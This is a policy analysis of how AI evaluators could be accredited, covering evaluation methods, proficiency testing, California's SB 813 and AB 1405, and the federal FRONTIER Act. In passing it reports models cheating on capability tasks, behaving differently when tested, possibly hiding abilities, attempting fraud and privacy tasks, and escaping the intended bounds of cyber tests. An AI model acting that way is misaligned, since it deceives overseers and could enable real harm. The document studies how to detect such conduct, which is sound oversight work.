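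VideoAmp may have left for reasons other than the JIC, since companies with no rival certificate, such as Meta and TikTok, have also abandoned Council audits. Nielsen withdrew Nielsen One Ads from the process in 2026, pending new methods, according to Daily Research News. Comscore holds both JIC certification and Council accreditation, so an easier certificate does not always displace a harder one. But it does make the harder one easier to give up, because the company can still advertise an official-sounding approval.

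The same could happen if several bodies were allowed to accredit AI evaluators. Developers who wanted a wider choice of evaluators could set up a quick scheme of their own, and an evaluator that struggled with a stricter accreditor could use that scheme instead. Requiring every scheme to meet a common minimum standard would help if someone other than the schemes enforced it.

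## What an accreditor would have to check in an AI evaluation

A common minimum standard for AI evaluators would have to specify what an accreditor's assessors should examine. Nielsen's auditors could ask for the diaries and count them. AI evaluations also leave records, and many common mistakes would show up in them.

### A dangerous-capability evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new AI model could break into a mid-sized company's network. The evaluator starts with a threat model, an account of who might do this and how the AI would help. The attacker might be a criminal with little training, a few thousand dollars and a week to spare.

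The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says evaluators should define a test's purpose and the exact ability it measures before running it. Assessors could ask for the written definition, check that it predates the results, and find out whether anyone with experience of real attacks reviewed it. It would be harder for them to judge whether the threat model is right. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members still consider it an open question whether an evaluation needs a threat model.

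The evaluator then chooses tasks that represent the threat. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches for a hidden string of text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises test real attacking ability or only puzzle-solving. An accreditor's own expert could try some of the tasks, check whether the answers are on the internet, and confirm that each task is solvable.

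Some test tasks contain faults that can distort the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that several of the Network's institutes ran together. The instructions for one hacking task referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, and that error alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Signs of trouble with the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of another's. Not all of those attempts failed because of the fault, but such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The Network also warns of the opposite error, in which a model scores well because it found solution files left in the test environment.

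Evaluators also choose the harness, which is the set of tools, memory, instructions and budget that the model works with. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long record of work. In a test by the UK institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

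OpenAI therefore recommends matching the harness to the claim. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the strongest credible harness. One who wants to compare two models should use the same budget, scoring, and harness, or small set of harnesses, for both. A test of safeguards should include whatever tools a real attacker would have. Assessors could check for mismatches, such as an evaluator reporting that a model "cannot" do something after testing it with a bare harness.

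OpenAI has a stake in this advice. It asks evaluators to try its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent. This request is hardly self-serving, since Codex probably makes the models look more capable. OpenAI also warns, correctly, that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. But a developer could use that warning to object to any unwelcome result, so an accreditor should ask who set the budget and why.

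Elicitation comes next, when the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings to draw out the model's full ability. The Network suggests setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments, using 70–80% for tuning, and leaving the rest untouched until the final run. Tuning on the same tasks that are reported can overstate the model's ability, and hardly tuning at all will understate it. Assessors could look for both faults if the evaluator kept a log of every setting it tried and dropped.

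An accreditor could not simply require a minimum token budget. In the joint exercise, one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set of tasks, yet doubling its budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. It would do better to ask for a graph of success against budget, which would show whether the curve had flattened. The cost per success also matters. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, each success costs $2,500 on average. A criminal gang might consider that cheap, even though a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

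Someone, or more often another AI model, then scores the attempts. The scoring can change the result a lot, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successes, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. An accreditor could pick transcripts at random, have its own experts grade them without seeing the evaluator's marks, and compare the two sets of marks. This may be the most useful check, because it tests the evaluator's judgement as well as its paperwork.

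The evaluator also has to compare the score with a threshold, usually one from the developer's safety policy. Assessors could check that the evaluator chose its decision rule in advance and accounted for uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a policy set its threshold at 24 hours, that result would be inconclusive, and reporting only the 12-hour estimate would mislead people. An accreditor can't settle where the threshold should be, because that is a policy question.

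The last step is the report, which OpenAI thinks should state the claim, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. Some of this may be too sensitive to publish. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about methods but would withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence. An accreditor bound by confidentiality could read the full version, as the Media Rating Council's members read audits that the public never sees.

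Assessors could also compare a report's summary with its analysis. This would have caught an error in the joint exercise's own report. In the statistical analysis, higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) hurt Model E and did not affect Model F, but the recommendations reverse the two models.

### Alignment evaluations have no answer key

Anyone can verify that a model found a hidden string of text, but competent people can disagree about whether a model misbehaved at all in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI raises alignment evaluations in a footnote without settling how to handle them, and the Network leaves them out of its guidance.

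The joint exercise also tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same transcript. The annotators had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some always chose pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess.

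A good safety result can also have a worrying cause. In Farsi, agents often only partly completed harmful tasks that they would have finished in English. The Canadian team concluded that this happened because the agents were bad at using tools with Farsi text, not because they were more careful. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

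An accreditor can inspect how an evaluator reached its verdict in an alignment evaluation, even though it can't determine whether the verdict is right. The evaluator should have defined misbehaviour before the test, had several people judge the same transcripts independently, and reported how often they disagreed. It should also have checked whether the model was capable of the harmful behaviour being tested. If the evaluator created an artificial situation to elicit misbehaviour, its report should describe the situation fully enough for readers to judge whether something similar could happen in real use.

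### Proficiency testing

Accreditors of ordinary laboratories use proficiency testing as well as records. In proficiency testing, an organizer sends the same item to several laboratories and compares their results. For a test of lead in water, the organizer might add a known amount of lead to clean water and send a bottle to each laboratory. The standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where such comparisons are available and appropriate.

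Each laboratory then receives a score:

z = (x − X)/s

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the best estimate of the right answer, and s is the standard deviation that the organizer considers acceptable for this kind of test. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more means the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. If competent laboratories' results follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, about 5% of their scores will fall outside ±2 by chance, and about 0.3% outside ±3.

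This table uses invented figures for five evaluators testing one model on the same set of hacking tasks, with s set at 4 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Tasks solved | z if X is 60% | z if X is 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B | 57% | −0.75 | 0.00 |
| C | 51% | −2.25 | −1.50 |
| D | 46% | −3.50 | −2.75 |
| E | 75% | 3.75 | 4.50 |

The 60% comes from an especially careful run by a reference laboratory, and the 57% is the median of the five results. If the organizer uses the median as the standard, C no longer gets a warning, and D gets a warning instead of failing, because the weak evaluators' own results have lowered the standard.

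Evaluator E fails either way, but E may be the best of the five. When labs measure lead, a reading that is too high is as wrong as one that is too low. In a capability test, though, if E's successes are genuine, the model can do the task and the other evaluators failed to draw the ability out. E might also have counted cheating as success. An accreditor can't tell from the z-score which explanation is right, and so would have to read E's transcripts before penalizing anyone. Punishing outliers automatically would encourage evaluators to stay close to the average.

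The evaluators must all test the same system, but the Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A model with downloadable weights would be safer because nobody can quietly change it. The small number of evaluators is harder to fix, since few of them test for the same danger and a median of two or three results means little.

For alignment, an organizer could train a known flaw into a model and see which evaluators find it. This would show whether an evaluator can find planted flaws, though natural ones may be subtler.

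### What happened when institutes tested the same model

The closest thing to a proficiency test of AI evaluators took place in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since changed its name, reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

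The American team found that the model got 96.4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems right, the British team found 94.8%, and the Singaporean team found 89.9%. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%. The institutes did not calculate z-scores, but with X at 96% and s at 2 points, the correction would have raised Singapore's z-score from −3.05 to 0.1.

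A reading-comprehension test produced a larger gap, which debugging could not close because the teams had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans, who told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time on the instructions, got a score of 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3, both with basic instructions. The Americans reported an uncertainty of only 0.3 points and the British 0.4, far too little to explain the 9.4-point difference between their scores. An accreditor who checked only whether the margins of error were calculated properly would have passed both teams without discovering the gap.

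These were easy tests that the model had nearly mastered. The later exercise by Seah and colleagues involved agents that use tools over many steps, and it exposed more disagreement. Human annotators and two AI models graded the fraud and privacy tests. Depending on the language, one AI grader differed from the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. Some agents began a malicious task, then paused to ask a question. The humans failed these agents for starting, while some AI graders passed them because they hadn't finished.

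The agents were also inconsistent. When two models attempted 79 hacking tasks ten times each, about half the tasks had both successes and failures (49% for one model and 57% for the other). An evaluator who tried each task once could easily conclude that a model can't do something it does a third of the time. Uncertainty about the overall success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, so an accreditor could expect evaluators to try each task roughly that many times.

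Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests, and each institute varied different settings in the hacking tests, so the exercise was not a true comparison of independent teams. It provides more evidence about graders and settings. The 2024 exercise did compare teams, and sharing code and transcripts resolved the disagreements caused by errors. Broadcasters and Nielsen had no comparable material when they argued over people meters.

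### Methods that expire between audits

The Council's annual audits suited household diaries, which changed little from year to year, but AI tests become outdated faster. By March 2026, METR's set of software tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so many of the tasks that the results barely distinguished between them. Cotra blamed this for the enormous uncertainty interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. She added that the set had few long tasks and that METR had guessed how long a human would need for them more often than for short ones.

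METR had added much longer tasks by November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and an auditor approves a task set whose longest tasks are five times that horizon. The horizon would pass the longest task in a little over nine months, and by the next annual audit it would be 1.6 times the length of that task. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour replacement tasks would also take 3,200 hours of work.

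The new tasks may also be harder to audit. According to Newsroom America, some are open-ended and require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's own staff judged none of the designs useful. An auditor can rerun a program that checks for a hidden string of text, but would need its own experts to check the staff's opinion of those designs.

Outside statisticians have found that some of METR's results are more reliable than others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks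 and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's score, which is a problem for safety policies because their thresholds apply to the score.

An accreditor could approve an evaluator's procedure for changing its methods instead of approving each method. Some laboratory accreditors already do this through a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory add or modify tests within a field before the next assessment. METR has done roughly what such a scheme would require. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and switched software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. The accreditor could also require a review before the annual visit if a set of tasks nears saturation.

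### Is the science too immature to accredit?

Sceptics can argue that an accreditor needs settled methods to enforce, and that AI evaluation has few. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors' results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking, and that accreditation standards are at an early stage. Its members are the companies that evaluators would examine, so they may not want accreditation to come quickly, but the description is fair.

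The Network's guidance shows how little governments have agreed on so far. It covers automated tests that someone else has already built, but not how to build a test, how to interpret the results, or how to test safeguards, agents or a model's tendencies. It doesn't cover most of what METR and Apollo Research do. According to UK AISI, the Network plans to address agents next.

Early accreditation could also do harm. Assessors prefer work they can check against a list, so evaluators might drop exploratory work in favour of tests that produce a simple score. The Network has a similar worry about automated grading, which can favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score over the ones that matter.

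An accreditor can start by checking evaluators' processes, staff, security and disclosure. Many of the faults in this section were ordinary, such as a wrong file name, software that misread answers, and a summary that contradicted the analysis it summarized, and catching them doesn't require a mature science of AI evaluation. An accreditor could test staff by giving them transcripts in which it knows the model cheated and counting how many they spot. It could also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, failed runs and the developer's redactions.

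Security is the most urgent of these. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Some such tests deliberately use models with lowered safeguards. An evaluator that can't contain the model it is testing is dangerous, however good its methods are. Computer security already has long-established audits.

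The Council's history supports starting this way, since its first standards required honesty about methods without choosing between diaries and meters. But a bad method, even honestly described, does more damage in AI evaluation, because a poor test for biological weapons risk might lead to the release of a dangerous model, whereas a poor radio diary misprices some advertising. Customers also tend to take approval of a process as approval of the result, as Google's claims about YouTube showed.

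An accreditor could reasonably start now by checking an evaluator's process, staff, security and disclosure, provided that each certificate names the kinds of test it covers. It could add checks of technical competence field by field, as proficiency tests become available. Proficiency tests for cyber evaluations are the most likely to come first, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Until there is a convincing proficiency test for alignment evaluations, an accreditor could say that an evaluator had worked carefully and disclosed its methods, but not that its verdict on a model's alignment was likely to be right.

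## California's designated verification organizations and auditor registry

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators, which his office called the first of their kind in the country. SB 813 lets an evaluator apply to the state for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars unregistered firms from selling certain audits. Both laws put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge. Their requirements mostly concern an evaluator's staff, conflicts of interest and records.

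### How an evaluator becomes an IVO

By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its application requirements, its designation criteria and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets no date for the first designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

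That last criterion includes having "no operational or management dependence" on the company being assessed. If the agency counts METR's use of Anthropic's offices, tools and free model access as dependence, it will rule out the arrangement that has let outsiders examine a developer most closely so far.

An IVO may charge a developer "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the findings. A developer that dislikes the findings can still hire a different IVO next time, and experiments with auditors in other industries have found that this kind of pressure affects their work.

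The agency must also consider grounds for revoking an IVO's designation, including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. SB 813 leaves open how the agency would resolve disputes over an evaluator's methods. It requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may catch each other's self-serving arguments, as broadcasters sometimes do on the Media Rating Council, but they share an interest in lenient criteria. Unlike the Council's members, the working groups' members will only advise.

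Designation is voluntary for evaluators, and no developer has to hire an IVO. Designation also gives an IVO no right of access to a developer's models, records or staff. Each year, an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. The report is about the IVO itself, so the public may learn nothing from it about the models the IVO tested.

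It is also unclear how well the law fits the organizations that test frontier models. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", meaning someone who performs covered AI audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. But METR and Apollo Research mostly test what models can do and how they behave. Under another clause, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register, so legislators probably meant to admit such evaluators, but the agency will have to reconcile the two provisions.

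The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, complained that the bill set few objective qualifications. An applicant would not need a minimum amount of experience, accreditation under a recognized scheme, or independent validation of its methods (BSA, 2026). The criticism is sound, although some of BSA's members develop AI and would rather not face outside audits at all. The law doesn't require proficiency testing either. The agency could add all of these requirements, because the law leaves the criteria largely to its judgement.

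### What the registry requires

Under AB 1405, the agency must open the auditor registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Registration therefore works partly like a licence, but nobody tests an auditor's skill first. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor lists any accreditations it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and submits its standard operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets.

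Registered auditors must assign people who are competent to do the work, and must follow several rules on independence:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safety control it designed for the company.
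- People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had a material part in what the audit covers.

Earlier, stricter drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing any company that had employed the auditor in the 12 months before. Legislators replaced the first restriction with the ban on job talks during the audit, so an auditor can now apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. They narrowed the second to people who had worked on the matter in question.

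A long cooling-off period would have excluded or deterred many of the few people who know how to evaluate frontier models, because they have worked for developers or might want to. The weaker rule would still forbid job talks like those one member of METR's team had with Anthropic, if they took place during a covered audit.

The auditor must explain in its report what the audit found, which faults the company could fix and how, and what evidence or access the auditor lacked. The report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep its supporting records for ten years and may not punish employees who report its violations to the state. Members of the public can also report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency gives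 it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This exemption is defensible because accountants already have detailed ethical rules and a regulator that can punish them. The Media Rating Council also relies on accounting firms for its audits. But knowing how to check a company's controls doesn't qualify a firm to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. The exemption also means that two auditors doing the same job will answer to different bodies.

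The registry may get little use at first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis, noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits despite numerous attempts. In 2025, for example, legislators removed an annual audit from the bill that became the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A voluntary audit of whether a developer was following its framework would apparently count as a covered audit, but a simple test of whether a model can write malicious code probably would not.

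### The theory behind the first draft

SB 813 began in 2025 as a much more ambitious bill. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set their own standards and certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model or application could have used the certificate as a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

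Fathom, which hoped to become one of these certifiers, sponsored the bill. The draft closely resembled a proposal by Dean Ball, who was a fellow there. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a government commission that licenses several private regulators. A developer can choose one of these regulators to set its safety and security standards and audit it annually. In return, people harmed when someone misuses the developer's models can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for injuries and losses. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

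Ball mainly argues that tort law already governs AI by default in the United States, and does so badly. Judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would set the first safety standards, in whatever cases came before them. Courts commonly ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, but since people can use intelligence for almost anything, Ball thinks almost any misuse of an advanced model might count as foreseeable. The system is also expensive. By the estimates Ball cites, about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

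Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. The law largely protects providers of both when customers misuse their services. Victims of telephone fraud, for instance, can't sue the phone company. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people who keep making them, whereas a phone company can't build a network that blocks lies. Ball's own list of safeguards for developers includes monitoring for illicit requests.

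Ball expects a central government regulator to adapt too slowly, and thinks competing private regulators would keep costs down and try new methods, such as using AI to write evaluations and monitor compliance. Much of this argument comes from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Why a shield might reward lenient certifiers

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first draft, objected mainly that a certified company would have little financial reason to keep looking for dangers and that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. It illustrated the first objection with a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If a vehicle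 then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer.

This is a strong objection to the bill but a weaker one to Ball's plan, which excludes self-driving cars and protects only developers, and only when someone else misuses the model. The bill protected everyone who used a certified product, even if they were grossly negligent.

The worry about lenient certifiers applies to both. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator had certified would immediately lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be careless.

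A hypothetical example shows how large that threat would have to be. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims to cost $50 million a year, and a certificate from either a strict or a lenient certifier would block them all. Meeting the strict certifier's standards costs $20 million a year and meeting the lenient one's costs $2 million, so the developer saves $18 million a year by choosing the lenient one. Losing protection for a full year would cost $50 million, so the lenient certifier is cheaper unless the chance of revocation is above 36% a year. If the developer could get a new certificate within three months, a revocation would cost it only $12.5 million in claims, less than one year's savings.

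Timing would weaken the threat of revocation further. Under the first draft of SB 813, the developer's defence depended on whether the product was certified when the injury happened. If a disaster revealed that a certifier was careless and the Attorney General then revoked its designation, the developer would still have had its defence against claims by the victims of that disaster.

The government might also hesitate to use the power, because revocation would punish a certifier's careful clients along with the careless ones. Ball acknowledges that revocation is a "blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct. The Media Rating Council was reluctant to suspend Nielsen for a similar reason.

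The shortage of evaluators would make revocation even harder. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. A coalition of child-safety and technology groups doubted that anyone except Fathom could meet the bill's requirements. The draft also seemed to require the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier. It did not let the Attorney General modify a certifier's plan, and it had each certifier audit its own independence from the industry.

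### From liability shield to voluntary designation

State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, gave up the near-immunity at the committee's hearing in April 2025. The bill then changed several more times, as the digests on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who would approve evaluators | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate is a defence unless the misconduct was intentional |
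| May 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria and standards from the commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (final law) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The presumption was a much smaller reward than the original defence. A victim could overcome it with contrary evidence, and people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. Ball had mentioned a presumption as a possible compromise, but warned that some developers might then choose not to take part.

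By July 2026 the bill would have had the commission write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedures, which include public comment and court review. On 24 August legislators removed both the commission and the standards, a change that BSA welcomed. The state will therefore decide who is fit to evaluate AI without having its own standards for what makes a system safe.

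Only one sentence remains of the liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. BSA complained that the law doesn't specify who identifies a standard, or how, and that companies might feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people harmed by companies, had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, which, if correct, means the provision changes little.

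It also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Under the first draft, any valid certificate would have blocked a negligence claim, however weak the examination behind it. Now a victim's lawyers can challenge the audit itself. A thorough audit might hurt a developer in court if the report described a fault that the developer then failed to fix. Some developers may therefore prefer no audit to a rigorous one, and SB 813 allows this.

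### Who wanted the laws

Fathom kept sponsoring SB 813 even after the bill lost the immunity that Ball considered the main incentive for developers to join. By July 2026 the bill also had support from AI safety groups, children's advocates and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. Would-be auditors had an interest in the registry, and BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, testified for AB 1405.

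The Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills, although its reasons changed with the drafts. In 2025 it said that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise and that SB 813 shut industry out of the certifying organizations. It called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors had no objective standards to follow, according to Citizen Portal. In a joint letter with other business groups, it asked for independent, properly credentialed auditors who would face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee reasonably took this letter as evidence that the state needed to build such a framework. Waiting for qualified auditors before requiring audits won't help if nobody trains to be an auditor until audits are required.

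OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them and called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This put it at odds with BSA, of which it is a member. Neither bill requires a developer to do anything, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting them.

Anthropic has asked for much more than California enacted. In 2024 it favoured outside testing but thought the details needed years of trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. In an accompanying policy framework, Anthropic proposed that evaluators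 see the developer's unredacted risk reports and publish their own reviews. It suggested exploring a licence for evaluators, and paying them from government or pooled funds so that they would not depend on any one developer. These are general positions, however, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared on the Assembly committee's July list of supporters and opponents of SB 813.

### Virginia and Minnesota

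Other states have considered the same kind of organization. Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), introduced in January, would have written IVOs into state law, but legislators turned it into a feasibility study. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* told the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do, and what a system of IVOs would cost, and to report by 1 November 2026. If the commission favoured such a system, it also had to assess whether Virginia could license IVOs and which agency could run the scheme. It is sensible to answer these questions before passing a law, but California left several of them for its agency to work out afterwards.

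A Minnesota bill introduced in March 2026 would create an advisory council and a licence for IVOs, according to LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license evaluators nationally.

TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that a different scheme in each state could leave developers with conflicting sets of "best practices". Evaluators would have a similar problem, and small nonprofits would find it hardest to file several applications and keep up with several sets of rules. SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, but only "to the extent practicable".

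## The FRONTIER Act's federal licence for evaluators

A national licence could spare small evaluators from applying state by state. H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte of California introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would create one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who drafted the plan with Obernolte. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain an IVO, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide who may act as one.

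### Two kinds of outside check

The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires them to publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit whether they have followed it.

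This auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

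A developer could pass this audit by following a weak framework, much as a ratings service could once satisfy the Media Rating Council by honestly describing a poor method. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how weak they could be.

An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. A developer needs an IVO only if it is "very large", meaning it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Such a developer also needs the yearly audit.

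Because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, a start-up that had spent $15 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would need neither an audit nor an IVO. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would have to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing them. Yet such advances would be a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let smaller companies build dangerous models.

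### What an applicant must show

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, following the normal federal procedure of public notice and comment. An applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use
- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change
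- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. No applicant could meet the second requirement if the Under Secretary took it literally, because only the developer can fix the faults an evaluator finds. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably ask whether the plan is likely to reveal serious faults.

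The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

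Suppose a model brings $5 billion a year in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $200 billion. The expected cost is $200 million a year, so the model passes easily. A second model with the same risk but only $100 million a year in benefits would fail. The IVO would therefore have to estimate a model's benefits, which METR and Apollo Research do not do now. The developer would have the best data on those benefits and a reason to exaggerate them.

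### Losing a licence when a model fails

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, neglected its duties or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the fix.

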